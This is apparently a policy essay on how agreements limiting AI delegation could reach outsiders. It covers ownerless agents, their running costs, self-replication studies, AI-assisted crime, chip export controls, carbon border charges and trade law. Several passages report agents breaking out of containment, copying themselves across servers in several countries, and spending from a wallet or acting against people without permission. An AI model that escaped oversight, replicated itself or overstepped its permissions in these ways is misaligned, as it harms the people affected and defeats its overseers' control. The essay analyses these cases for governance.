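An ownerless agent is one that no identifiable person directs or answers for, so a regulator has nobody to fine. If a bookkeeper uses an AI model, the regulator can fine the bookkeeper without ever seeing the model. In four other arrangements, an agent looks ownerless from outside, but a court still has somebody or something to pursue.

| Arrangement | Who directs it | Whom a court could pursue |
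|---|---|---|
| Agent with an anonymous owner | A person who hides their name | The owner, if police find them |
| Company managed by AI | AI, on the shareholders' behalf | The company and its assets |
| Blockchain organisation | Token holders, by voting | The organisation, and perhaps its voters |
| Model outside its developer's control | Nobody, or whoever stole it | The developer or the thief |
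| Ownerless agent | Nobody | Nobody |

A blockchain organisation follows rules written as a program on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers copy and none can alter alone. In 2023 a US court treated one such organisation, Ooki DAO, as a person that could be sued, and ordered it to pay $643,542 after nobody appeared to defend it.

The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July had an owner throughout, so California had someone to sue. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, which have both happened, from full escape, which he considers hypothetical but perhaps near.

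An agent could become ownerless by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines an owner who dies, loses the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or belongs to a blockchain organisation whose members lose interest. The agent would go on trading and paying its bills. If its money ran out, it would freeze until somebody sent it more, perhaps decades later. With nobody watching, its behaviour could drift far from what the owner wanted. Some people might also abandon an agent on purpose, as an experiment or to avoid blame.

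### What it costs to stay running

An ownerless agent needs computing power, money to pay for it, accounts with the services it uses, and people willing to deal with it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its model, servers, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. The paper cites a cheap model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day, and a man who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. On those figures, an agent would clear about $5 a day.

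Agents also waste money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy information for a client, partly from simulated sellers, and nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. Estimated waste ranged from $21 of every $100 spent with Claude Fable 5.2 to $71 with GPT-6 Luna. At those rates, an agent would spend between $30 and $82 a day to get $24 worth of computing and services, and the blogging agent would lose money. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since it is harder to overpay for a server than for data from a dishonest seller.

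An agent could keep any AI company from cutting it off by renting its own chip and running an open-weight model. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, this costs at least $48 a day, or about $1,440 a month. Few agents seem able to earn that much by themselves.

The most direct test of this is *OpenLife*, in which Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600 and had to earn enough to keep running. None did before the money ran out, so the researchers began giving them $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5, or eight hours' worth of that allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had written and published. The researchers attribute the failure partly to the agents being much worse at finding profitable problems than at solving problems they were given.

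The other obstacle was that the internet is built for human users. Because of phone verification and tests that screen out bots, the researchers had to create the agents' accounts. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues more generally that whatever an agent does ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, bank account or keys. However, criminals sell ways around checks such as phone verification. In October 2025 Europol helped shut down a service that rented out phone numbers from about 40,000 active SIM cards. Its customers had used them to open more than 49 million online accounts.

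Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold money without a bank, and some AI and cloud services accept it. But as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because whoever runs its servers can still switch them off.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

An agent that could copy itself to new machines would be much harder to switch off. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills this would take, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep access to it.

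These were simplified versions of single steps. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four 13% of the time. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found two usable studies of autonomous replication. They read one, RepliBench, as evidence against the ability and the other as evidence for it, so they rated the evidence "speculative". They covered only models released up to mid-2025.

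Later models do much better. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. The Claude models copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one run it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

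Each target had one easy weakness and no defences. The researchers had also ordered the attack, so the results show that the models were able to carry it out, not that they were inclined to. One outside expert told Live Science that this was "more a worm with a planner attached". But worms are harmful too, and the models released since are probably better at such attacks.

Qu and colleagues point out that a family of copies grows only if new copies appear faster than hosts shut old ones down. Suppose each copy clears $5 a day and a new one costs $100 to set up. A copy then needs 20 days to pay for another, so the family shrinks as long as hosts find each copy within 20 days on average. Copies that steal computing don't have to earn the setup money first, so this limit no longer applies. In tests, Qwen3.6-27B took about 54 minutes per machine, so if real servers were as weak as the test ones,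 defenders would have less than an hour to find each copy.

### Known cases with no owner

There appear to be no documented cases of an AI agent with no owner. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues noted the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, which would cover their own costs, move between hosts and adapt without human involvement. The closest cases can all be traced to someone.

- Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet that came to be worth millions of dollars, was created by a known developer, Andy Ayrey.
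- Spore.fun's agents hold wallets, issue tokens and breed. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), Marvin Tong of the Phala Network developed it. An agent can have two offspring once its tokens reach a set total value, and the token holders vote on what the offspring will be like.
- The Automaton, a published template from Conway, creates its own wallet when it first starts, but then begins to carry out an instruction from its creator. It has to earn enough to keep running or it stops, Bankless reports.
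- In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), one person starts a network of servers that is meant to buy more servers for itself. The tests ran on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market.

Most such agents don't last. build or die's *The Graveyard*, a page on a platform hosting agents that run on a deposit, lists 66 that have stopped, some because their users ended them. The agents that have caused trouble had known operators. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June an OpenAI research model testing a trading app spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use, though the tokens had little real value. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents that AISI was testing in July took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI contained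 the agents within about an hour of discovering it.

A count of zero could miss cases, because some trading programs have probably outlived their owners already, and nobody would notice as long as the programs paid their fees. Even so, ownerless agents are nowhere near a decisive advantage. A million of them, each making a profit of $5 a day, would together make about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 0.002% of world output.

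### Crime that people delegate to AI

Criminals who run their own agents and hide their names are a much more immediate problem than ownerless agents. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Claude chose which data to take and helped to set the ransoms, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. The report also described a chat service that used AI to help romance scammers write to their victims and had more than 10,000 users a month. Another case involved a seller who charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware that AI had helped to write.

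In November 2025 Anthropic reported an intrusion campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. The AI used, Anthropic's Claude, did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details. Criminals could delegate intrusions to AI in the same way.

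Anthropic can see only its own customers, and nobody sees what criminals do with open-weight models on their own machines, so Anthropic's reports can't show how much crime AI carries out. Europol warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI, but this is a forecast. In each case Anthropic reported, a person set the aim and stood to benefit, so none was full delegation.

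Criminals still gain more from delegation than most businesses do, because their victims suffer the harm from mistakes. An extortionist may live well on one success in 100 attempts, while a bank that got 99 of every 100 loans wrong would go bankrupt.

### Why agreements don't reach them

A state that breaks an agreement it has joined risks losing things such as trade, reputation or the other parties' restraint. A fraud ring can't sign a treaty, has no reputation to protect, and often works from a country that won't extradite its members. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that law imposes duties on persons. An AI isn't currently a legal person, so an ownerless agent can't even break the law.

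However, the last step of the holdout argument, in which one outsider's gains lead the parties to leave, is weak when the outsider is a criminal. Fraud already pays better than many honest jobs, and no government has legalised it in order to compete. An honest bank competes with other banks for customers, and if a criminal lender takes some of them, the bank will ask for more policing before it asks to replace its loan officers with AI.

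The case for delegation is stronger for defence. If attackers can break in within minutes, a hospital can't wait for someone to approve each countermeasure, so parties will want to let software block intruders by itself. An agreement should probably allow this, as it might allow automatic defence against missiles, but keep a person in charge of striking back.

### Pirates

Governments have dealt before with outlaws who belong to no state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try the people aboard. Applying this principle, called universal jurisdiction, to AI agents would let any country prosecute whoever launched a criminal agent, wherever the harm occurred.

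It would solve only part of the problem, as the campaign against Somali pirates shows. Jack Lang, a UN adviser, estimated in 2011 that patrols were releasing more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught, because few countries wanted to hold the trials. Attacks still fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, according to the International Maritime Bureau. Naval patrols helped, as did the armed guards and barbed wire that shipowners added to their ships. Some insurers charged less for ships that carried guards. These effects are hard to separate, but punishing pirates seems to have mattered less than making ships difficult to board.

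Universal jurisdiction over piracy exists partly because no state governs the high seas, whereas a server is always in some country. The rule for ships without a nationality fits ownerless agents better. Any warship may stop and board such a ship, because no state can object on its behalf. Similarly, a law could let any host shut down an agent that nobody takes responsibility for, and protect the host from being sued by an owner who turns up later.

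### Money launderers

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, puts pressure on banks and the states that supervise them. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and since 2019 the rules have also covered cryptocurrency exchanges. The task force publicly lists states that enforce the rules badly. Economists at the International Monetary Fund found in 2021 that a listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its output.

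This has changed what states do much more than it has hurt criminals. Europol estimated that EU countries confiscated only about 1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Moving the duty to intermediaries might work better against ownerless agents, because a launderer may need to get a sum past a bank only once, while an agent has to keep paying for its server. If each daily payment had an independent 1% chance of exposing the agent, it would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. In practice the checks wouldn't be independent, since a payment that passes on Monday will probably pass on Tuesday, but even weak checks, when repeated, threaten an agent more than a launderer.

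The duty to act against ownerless agents would fall on cloud companies, payment firms and insurers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. A host that found no real person behind an account could close it, and the companies that issue digital dollars could freeze the agent's money. Insurers could refuse to cover a host that didn't check. The main gap would be hosts in countries that ignored the rules, and a public list could put pressure on those countries. An agent on stolen machines pays no host, so the only remedy in that case is better security.

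Sanctions on ownerless software may fail. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Its creators had made some of the programs impossible to change or stop. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that these programs weren't property under the sanctions law because nobody could own them, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following year. Congress could change that law, but the case suggests that rules are easier to enforce against people who deal with ownerless software than against the software.

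### Identifying agents and making someone pay

Hosts can check whether an agent has an owner only if there is a reliable way to connect the two. LawAI's law article *How to Count AIs* calls this connection thin identity, which means that every action by an AI can be traced to some human. Thick identity means telling the AIs themselves apart, which is hard because they can copy themselves, split and merge. If a court wanted to ban a dishonest agent that had forty copies, each with its own memory, it would first have to decide whether they were all the same agent.

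CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued, and it would have to disclose its human owners and record every change of ownership publicly. AI agents need computing power whatever their goals, and A-corps would hold it for them, so the law could seize something that matters to them. The article also predicts that AIs controlling an A-corp would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, which would gradually sort them into stable units that respond to fines.

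Ownerless agents couldn't form an A-corp, because they have no human owner to disclose. If hosts served only registered entities, such agents would have to steal computing power or find someone to pose as the owner. Hu and Fangting imagine the second outcome in a story where a future standard requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. Attackers fake an owner's death to steal her agents, so the standard adds more checks. Eventually an agent hires people to pass the identity checks for an invented heir and inherits itself, with all its paperwork in order. The answer may be to make the named owner fully liable, because someone who would lend their name for $100 might refuse if they could lose their house.

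Liability works only if somebody can pay. If an agent with $2,000 does $1 million of damage, seizing its wallet leaves the victims $998,000 short. Qu and colleagues suggest the law could require such agents to carry insurance or post a bond, but warn that treating an agent as a legal person could shield the people behind it. They would also hold liable those who enable an agent or profit from it.

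Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent, while in practice one agent often splits a job among specialist agents built by other companies. If a travel agent's software passes a booking to another company's payment agent, and that agent leaks the customer's card number, each company can blame the other. Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). That gives the customer a company to sue, though not necessarily the one at fault. NIST, the US standards agency, began work in February 2026 on standards for agents, including how to identify them.

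Crimes that depend on intent are harder still to prosecute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an agent that plans a crime and hires people for small tasks, none of whom knows the whole plan. The helpers don't know enough to be guilty, and the law can't convict the agent because it isn't a person. A civil duty on whoever launched or hosted the agent wouldn't require proof of intent.

An A-corp is also a company in which AIs may make every decision, and a limit on delegation might forbid that. A-corps could coexist with such a limit if they were free to run warehouses or trade on their own account but had to employ people to make any decision the agreement reserves for humans, such as refusing a loan. Otherwise, a government that wanted to be able to sue every agent might end up licensing the full delegation it had promised to prevent.

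## Trade restrictions and market access as pressure on outsiders

A state or company outside an agreement usually depends on the parties for things such as chips, customers and banks, and the parties can use that dependence to put pressure on it in several ways. An ownerless agent is less exposed to this pressure because it needs little more than a host willing to sell it computing power.

| Tool | Example | How an outsider gets around it |
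|---|---|---|
| Deny an input | Refuse to sell AI chips | Smuggles chips, rents them abroad or makes its own |
| Charge for or ban a product | Put a carbon charge on imported steel | Sells elsewhere, or hides how it made the product |
| Reserve a benefit for members | Let a lender licensed in one party lend in all of them | Does without |

Each tool works best against a different kind of outsider. A haven depends on foreign customers, so a charge on its services could ruin it. Denying chips does the most harm to a country that wants heavy automation but can't make its own. Neither tool affects someone who runs an open-weight model on a gaming computer and sells nothing abroad.

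Reserving a benefit is often the easiest of these to enforce, because a legal right, unlike goods, can't be smuggled. When the United Kingdom left the EU's single market, its banks lost the right to serve customers across the EU on a British licence, and the EU didn't need border checks to enforce the change.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the ten-actor example, a penalty above 2 on any actor that left would keep all ten inside. The other nine can impose that penalty together by each cutting off trade with the leaver. Suppose trade between any two actors is worth 0.25 to each. If all nine stop trading with the leaver, it loses 2.25 and would have done better to stay. If two of them keep trading with it, it loses only 1.75 and leaves anyway.

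Cutting trade hurts both sides. Each of the nine remaining members loses 0.25 while the sanction lasts and gains 1 if the leaver comes back. A year of sanctions is worth trying if it has more than a one in four chance of winning a year of restraint, though each member would rather let the others impose them. But if the leaver supplied most of the world's medicines, and trade with it were worth 1.5 to each member, cutting it off would hurt them more than its delegation does. The leaver would know this and wouldn't fear the threat.

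Sanctions get stronger as an agreement grows. Suppose there are ten actors, trade between any two is worth 0.5 to each, and members trade only with each other, which leaves the outsiders to trade among themselves. When the agreement has six members, an outsider that joined would gain six trading partners and lose three, a net gain of 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would give up by limiting its AI delegation. When the agreement has seven, an outsider would gain seven partners and lose two, a net gain of 2.5, so it would join and the last two would follow. But a member of an agreement of seven or fewer would do better by leaving. An agreement of eight or more therefore grows to ten, one of six or fewer shrinks, and one of seven could do either, depending on who moves first.

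The penalty needed to deter an outsider depends on its size. If three of the ten actors merged, the merged actor would gain 9 by delegating and bear 9 of the harm, so it would need no penalty. But a government that ignored the harm to its own people would count only the gain of 3 for each of the three original actors. Trade sanctions are also weaker against a large outsider, because much of its trade is internal and fewer actors remain to shut it out.

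| Outsider's size, out of ten | Trade between any two actors must be worth more than | Each remaining actor then loses | Each gains if the outsider restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 5 |

Trade restrictions against an outsider with half of world output hurt the parties as much as the outsider. The parties also have more to gain from bringing in an outsider that large, so restrictions could still work if they are willing to accept the losses. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, falls between the first two rows of the table. When it held out against the global minimum tax, the other countries gave it an exemption instead of making it join.

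### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for using trade this way is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its trade rules, in the current text of *Article 4* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties were also to list products containing the chemicals and stop buying those products from non-parties. They promised not to subsidise exports of equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals.

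Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but it is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed. According to Brack, who has studied their history, the rules were meant both to bring countries into the treaty and to stop production moving to countries outside it, and negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more. Countries also had other reasons to join. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs, and chemical companies developed substitutes. Because nearly everyone joined, the parties rarely had to enforce the bans, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed.

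Article 4 also asked the parties to consider restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Electronics factories, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that did not remain in the finished product. A customs officer can test what is in a cylinder, but a board cleaned with a CFC looks just like one cleaned with water. In UNEP's *Decision V/17* of November 1993, the parties decided that restricting such goods was "not feasible" at that stage and asked their technical panel to review the matter regularly.

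In an agreement to limit AI delegation, the chip is comparable to the ozone-depleting chemical, and a loan decided by software is comparable to a circuit board made with that chemical. The ozone treaty could do without a rule on circuit boards because its ban on the chemical covered so much. A delegation agreement needs a rule on things like the loan, because it leaves chips and models in use and restricts only some of what people do with them.

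Paragraph 8 would be worth copying. It lets a non-party trade as if it had joined, provided the parties judge it to be in full compliance and it reports its data. Taiwan can't join most treaties, but it is home to TSMC, which Scher and colleagues say makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Without such a clause, an agreement that cut off trade with non-parties would cut its members off from their main supplier of advanced chips.

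### Climate clubs and the carbon border charge

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus modelled a "climate club", whose members charge an agreed minimum price for carbon emissions and put one flat tariff on everything they import from outsiders. The model divides the world into 15 regions, and each joins only if it is better off inside. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs did almost nothing about emissions. For a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% brought in nearly every region. A $50 price needed a tariff of about 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff fell well short.

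Tariffs this small are cheaper for members than cutting off trade, because a large bloc can push part of the cost onto foreign sellers. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate, but a large one probably would. His results suggest that the tariff has to rise steeply with the cost of the rule. A club that required human judges might need only a token tariff, but one that required people to run every large company might not hold together at any tariff its members would accept.

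The EU has come closest to putting this into practice. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen for the emissions from making them, to match what EU producers pay. For example, if making a tonne of imported steel emitted 2 tonnes of CO2, and an EU producer would have received free permits for 1.4 of them, the importer owes for the other 0.6. That comes to about €45 at the first-quarter price of €75.36 a tonne of CO2 (Argus Media, *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26*, 2026). If the steelmaker has already paid €10 for the same emissions at home, the importer owes €35.

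The charge has applied since 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that importers can start buying certificates for this year's goods in February 2027 and must surrender them by the end of September. *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows* (Silva, 2026) reports that EU imports of iron and steel were 65% above the usual level for the month in December 2025 and 27% below it in January. Importers seem to have rushed to bring in steel before the charge began, though the consultant who gave the figures cautioned that other steel tariffs may have contributed. The figures don't yet show that foreign steelmakers have become cleaner.

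There are some signs that carbon border charges push outside governments to price carbon, as a club should. The EU will deduct carbon prices paid in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom from its border charge (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). A government whose exporters face the charge can therefore tax the emissions itself and keep the money. South Korea's carbon market is older than the EU's charge, so the charge can't explain all of these schemes. The UK and the EU have also agreed to link their carbon markets, but there is still a dispute over who should exempt the other's exports first. Britain will exempt EU steel from its own new border charge a year before British exporters get the same treatment. The British steel industry wants that decision reversed (Haas 2026, *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM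 exemption for EU steel*).

A charge on steel alone gives a manufacturer abroad a reason to turn the steel into a simple product before exporting it. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on 1 December to limit this by covering 417 such products from 2028. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances. Parties to a delegation agreement would have to trace a longer chain of production. If they charged for loans decided by software, they would then have to decide whether to charge for a car whose maker used such loans, and few people would want to trace the loans that far.

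### How well chip controls have held

The MIRI draft agreement relies mainly on denying inputs to outsiders. Under Article VI, the treaty's technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. It would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, whose sale needs the unanimous consent of the executive council even when the buyer is a party. This is because chips last only a few years, while a country with the machines could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Scher and colleagues also present access to chips as a reason to join.

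The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had nevertheless moved in chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started from indictments and press reports, which described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that had been diverted or gone missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to about 530,000 by assuming that investigators see perhaps a quarter of the trade. The second used the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, and gave about 700,000. Epoch AI admits that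 the detection rate is close to a guess, and the first estimate depends heavily on it.

Other evidence is also consistent with chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

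The law also leaves a large gap, because a Chinese company can generally rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre as long as no Chinese company owns them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. His main example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many to Chinese firms. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 chips were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

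Penalties may be too small to stop illegal exports. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million of US penalties and forfeitures in twelve months, including $252 million from Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment. If a quarter of all illegal shipments led to a fine of twice their value, fines would average half the value of all the goods shipped illegally. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the maker's price, and that markup would cover the average fine. Prison is a stronger deterrent, and prosecutors have charged several people this year.

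Washington has also loosened its export rules, and since December 2025 it has allowed some sales of the H200, a chip somewhat better than the H100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million, though Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 have arrived. In November, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a report that nine governments had agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. China is therefore outside the existing chip club, whereas the agreement in the MIRI draft needs China to help run it.

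The draft would probably do better than the American controls because it would track chips from the start, and China would be helping to stop smuggling instead of buying the chips. The supply chain is narrow beyond ASML too, since two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. But denial would be much less effective if China were the holdout. SemiAnalysis calculated that China's largest chipmaker could produce tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity, though the processors would also need memory. China had planned to build that industry long before export controls gave it another reason to.

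Denying chips to outsiders also works better for enforcing a limit on training than a limit on delegation. If smuggling doubles the price of chips, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 more. Those chips could handle as many small loan applications as 2,160 loan officers, so the added cost is about $230 per officer replaced, or six hours' pay, which a lender would hardly notice. A country that wanted to automate its research would need hundreds of thousands of chips, so the higher price and the risk of discovery would matter a great deal.

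Scher and colleagues suggest that, if necessary, parties could stop non-parties from renting chips in the parties' data centres or using the parties' AI models over the internet. This would close the gap Megaspeed used, but the parties would lose sales, and non-parties could still use open-weight models. It would also affect uses of AI unrelated to the dispute. A country that objected to one rule about loan officers would lose its hospitals' AI as well, which would put more pressure on the country but also give it a better reason to find another supplier.

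### Proving that a person decided

A loan looks the same whether an officer or software approved it, so parties that want to charge for or exclude decisions made by software need evidence of how the lender made each one.

The EU's carbon charge on imports faces a similar problem, because inspecting a steel beam doesn't show how much coal was used to make it. The EU therefore puts the burden of proof on the seller's side. An importer without verified figures has to use default emissions values. A foreign producer that wants credit for a carbon price it paid must supply payment records and other evidence, which an independent certifier has to check. Parties to a delegation agreement could likewise presume that software made every decision sold from a non-party, and charge accordingly, until the seller proved otherwise.

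Proof that people made the decisions would be weaker than the proof available for steel. A blast furnace needs a certain amount of coal, so an auditor can compare fuel bills with output. The nearest equivalent for human decisions is working time. If an officer needs fifteen minutes per loan application, a million applications a year take 250,000 hours, or about 147 officers working 1,700 hours each. A lender with ten officers would have about a minute per application, which an auditor could work out from its payroll.

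A lender could employ all 147 officers and have them click "approve" without reading. It would then pay as much for officers as an honest lender does and lose the cost advantage that made cheating attractive. It might still want to cheat if the software decided better or faster than people, or if it could hire officers in a country with very low wages. Checking hours removes most of the commercial reason for full delegation, but it does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgment.

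Auditors could test for judgment by slipping in files with deliberate errors, as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. If an attentive officer catches each error 70% of the time, the chance of missing ten in a row is about six in a million, so ten files are enough to expose someone who isn't reading. The lender's software might learn to recognise the planted files and warn the officers, so auditors would have to make them look like real applications.

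Who does the checking matters as much as the method. In August 2012 a garment factory in Karachi was certified under SA8000, an international labour standard. The next month a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many trapped behind locked exits. Factories commonly choose and pay their own auditors, and a lender could shop around for one in the same way. The parties could appoint the auditors and pay them from a fee on all lenders, but the outsider's government would still have to let the auditors in.

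Audits also cost small firms more in proportion to their size. Das (2026), in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, describes small Indian steel exporters struggling with the costs and paperwork of the carbon charge and with lower European demand. Certification would probably be practical for lenders, insurers and hospitals that sell a few named kinds of decision in large volumes. But certifying shoes from factories that let AI run their purchasing would mean auditing ordinary management around the world.

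The Kimberley Process may be the closest existing scheme for goods whose history is hidden. Since 2003 it has tried to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies out of the market. A diamond from a rebel mine looks like any other, so participating governments certify each shipment of rough diamonds and refuse to trade with countries outside the scheme. Global Witness, a campaign group that helped create the scheme, left in 2011 because it thought governments were letting abuses through. The scheme survived, and mining countries had a strong reason to join because uncertified diamonds are hard to sell.

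### What trade law allows

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit how members may treat each other's goods and services. A party that wanted to keep out services from a WTO member would therefore have to justify the restriction. The WTO's services agreement allows measures necessary to protect public morals, public order or health, and lets governments regulate finance to protect customers and keep banks sound. A rule requiring every lender, domestic or foreign, to have a loan officer would have a good chance under these exceptions, but a rule that applied only to foreign lenders would not.

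In the case most like an AI haven, Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state that hosted online casinos, complained to the WTO when the United States blocked them. In 2005 the WTO's appeals judges accepted that the ban could protect public morals, but faulted the United States for not showing that it treated American companies the same way, since a federal law seemed to let them take online bets on horse races. The United States kept the ban, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. So a large country can shut out a haven at little cost even if it loses the case, but a small country like Antigua could put much less pressure on an outsider its own size or larger.

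Restrictions based on how goods are made are more doubtful legally. In 1998, WTO appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp caught with nets that drown sea turtles. They accepted the ban's aim but objected that the United States had negotiated with only some exporting countries and had demanded that exporters copy its own programme. They upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States made it more flexible. This suggests that parties to an AI delegation agreement should offer outsiders a real chance to negotiate and accept different ways of keeping people in charge. The EU similarly deducts carbon prices paid abroad from its carbon border charge, though Russia has still brought a WTO complaint against the charge.

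These rulings matter less than they used to. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges, and since then a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing. That makes it easier for parties to restrict outsiders' trade and for outsiders to retaliate.

The safest way to restrict trade with outsiders is under a WTO waiver. In 2003 WTO members granted one for the Kimberley Process, so that participants could refuse diamonds from countries outside it without breaking trade rules. Parties to an agreement to limit AI delegation could ask for a similar waiver. Approval formally requires three quarters of WTO members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so a holdout that belongs to the WTO could block the waiver meant to put pressure on it.

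## Surveillance and force, and the power they concentrate

Trade pressure works on outsiders that need something from the parties. It does little against a state that makes its own chips and accepts being poorer, or against someone who runs a downloaded model at home and sells nothing abroad. To stop these outsiders, the parties would first have to find them. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but finding every small user might mean watching everyone. Anyone who could watch everyone and force them to stop would hold the kind of concentrated power that limits on delegation are meant to prevent.

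### The case for watching everyone

The strongest case for accepting that cost is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of Bostrom's examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal, and among billions of people a few would use the bomb out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

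Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes or solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it's unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

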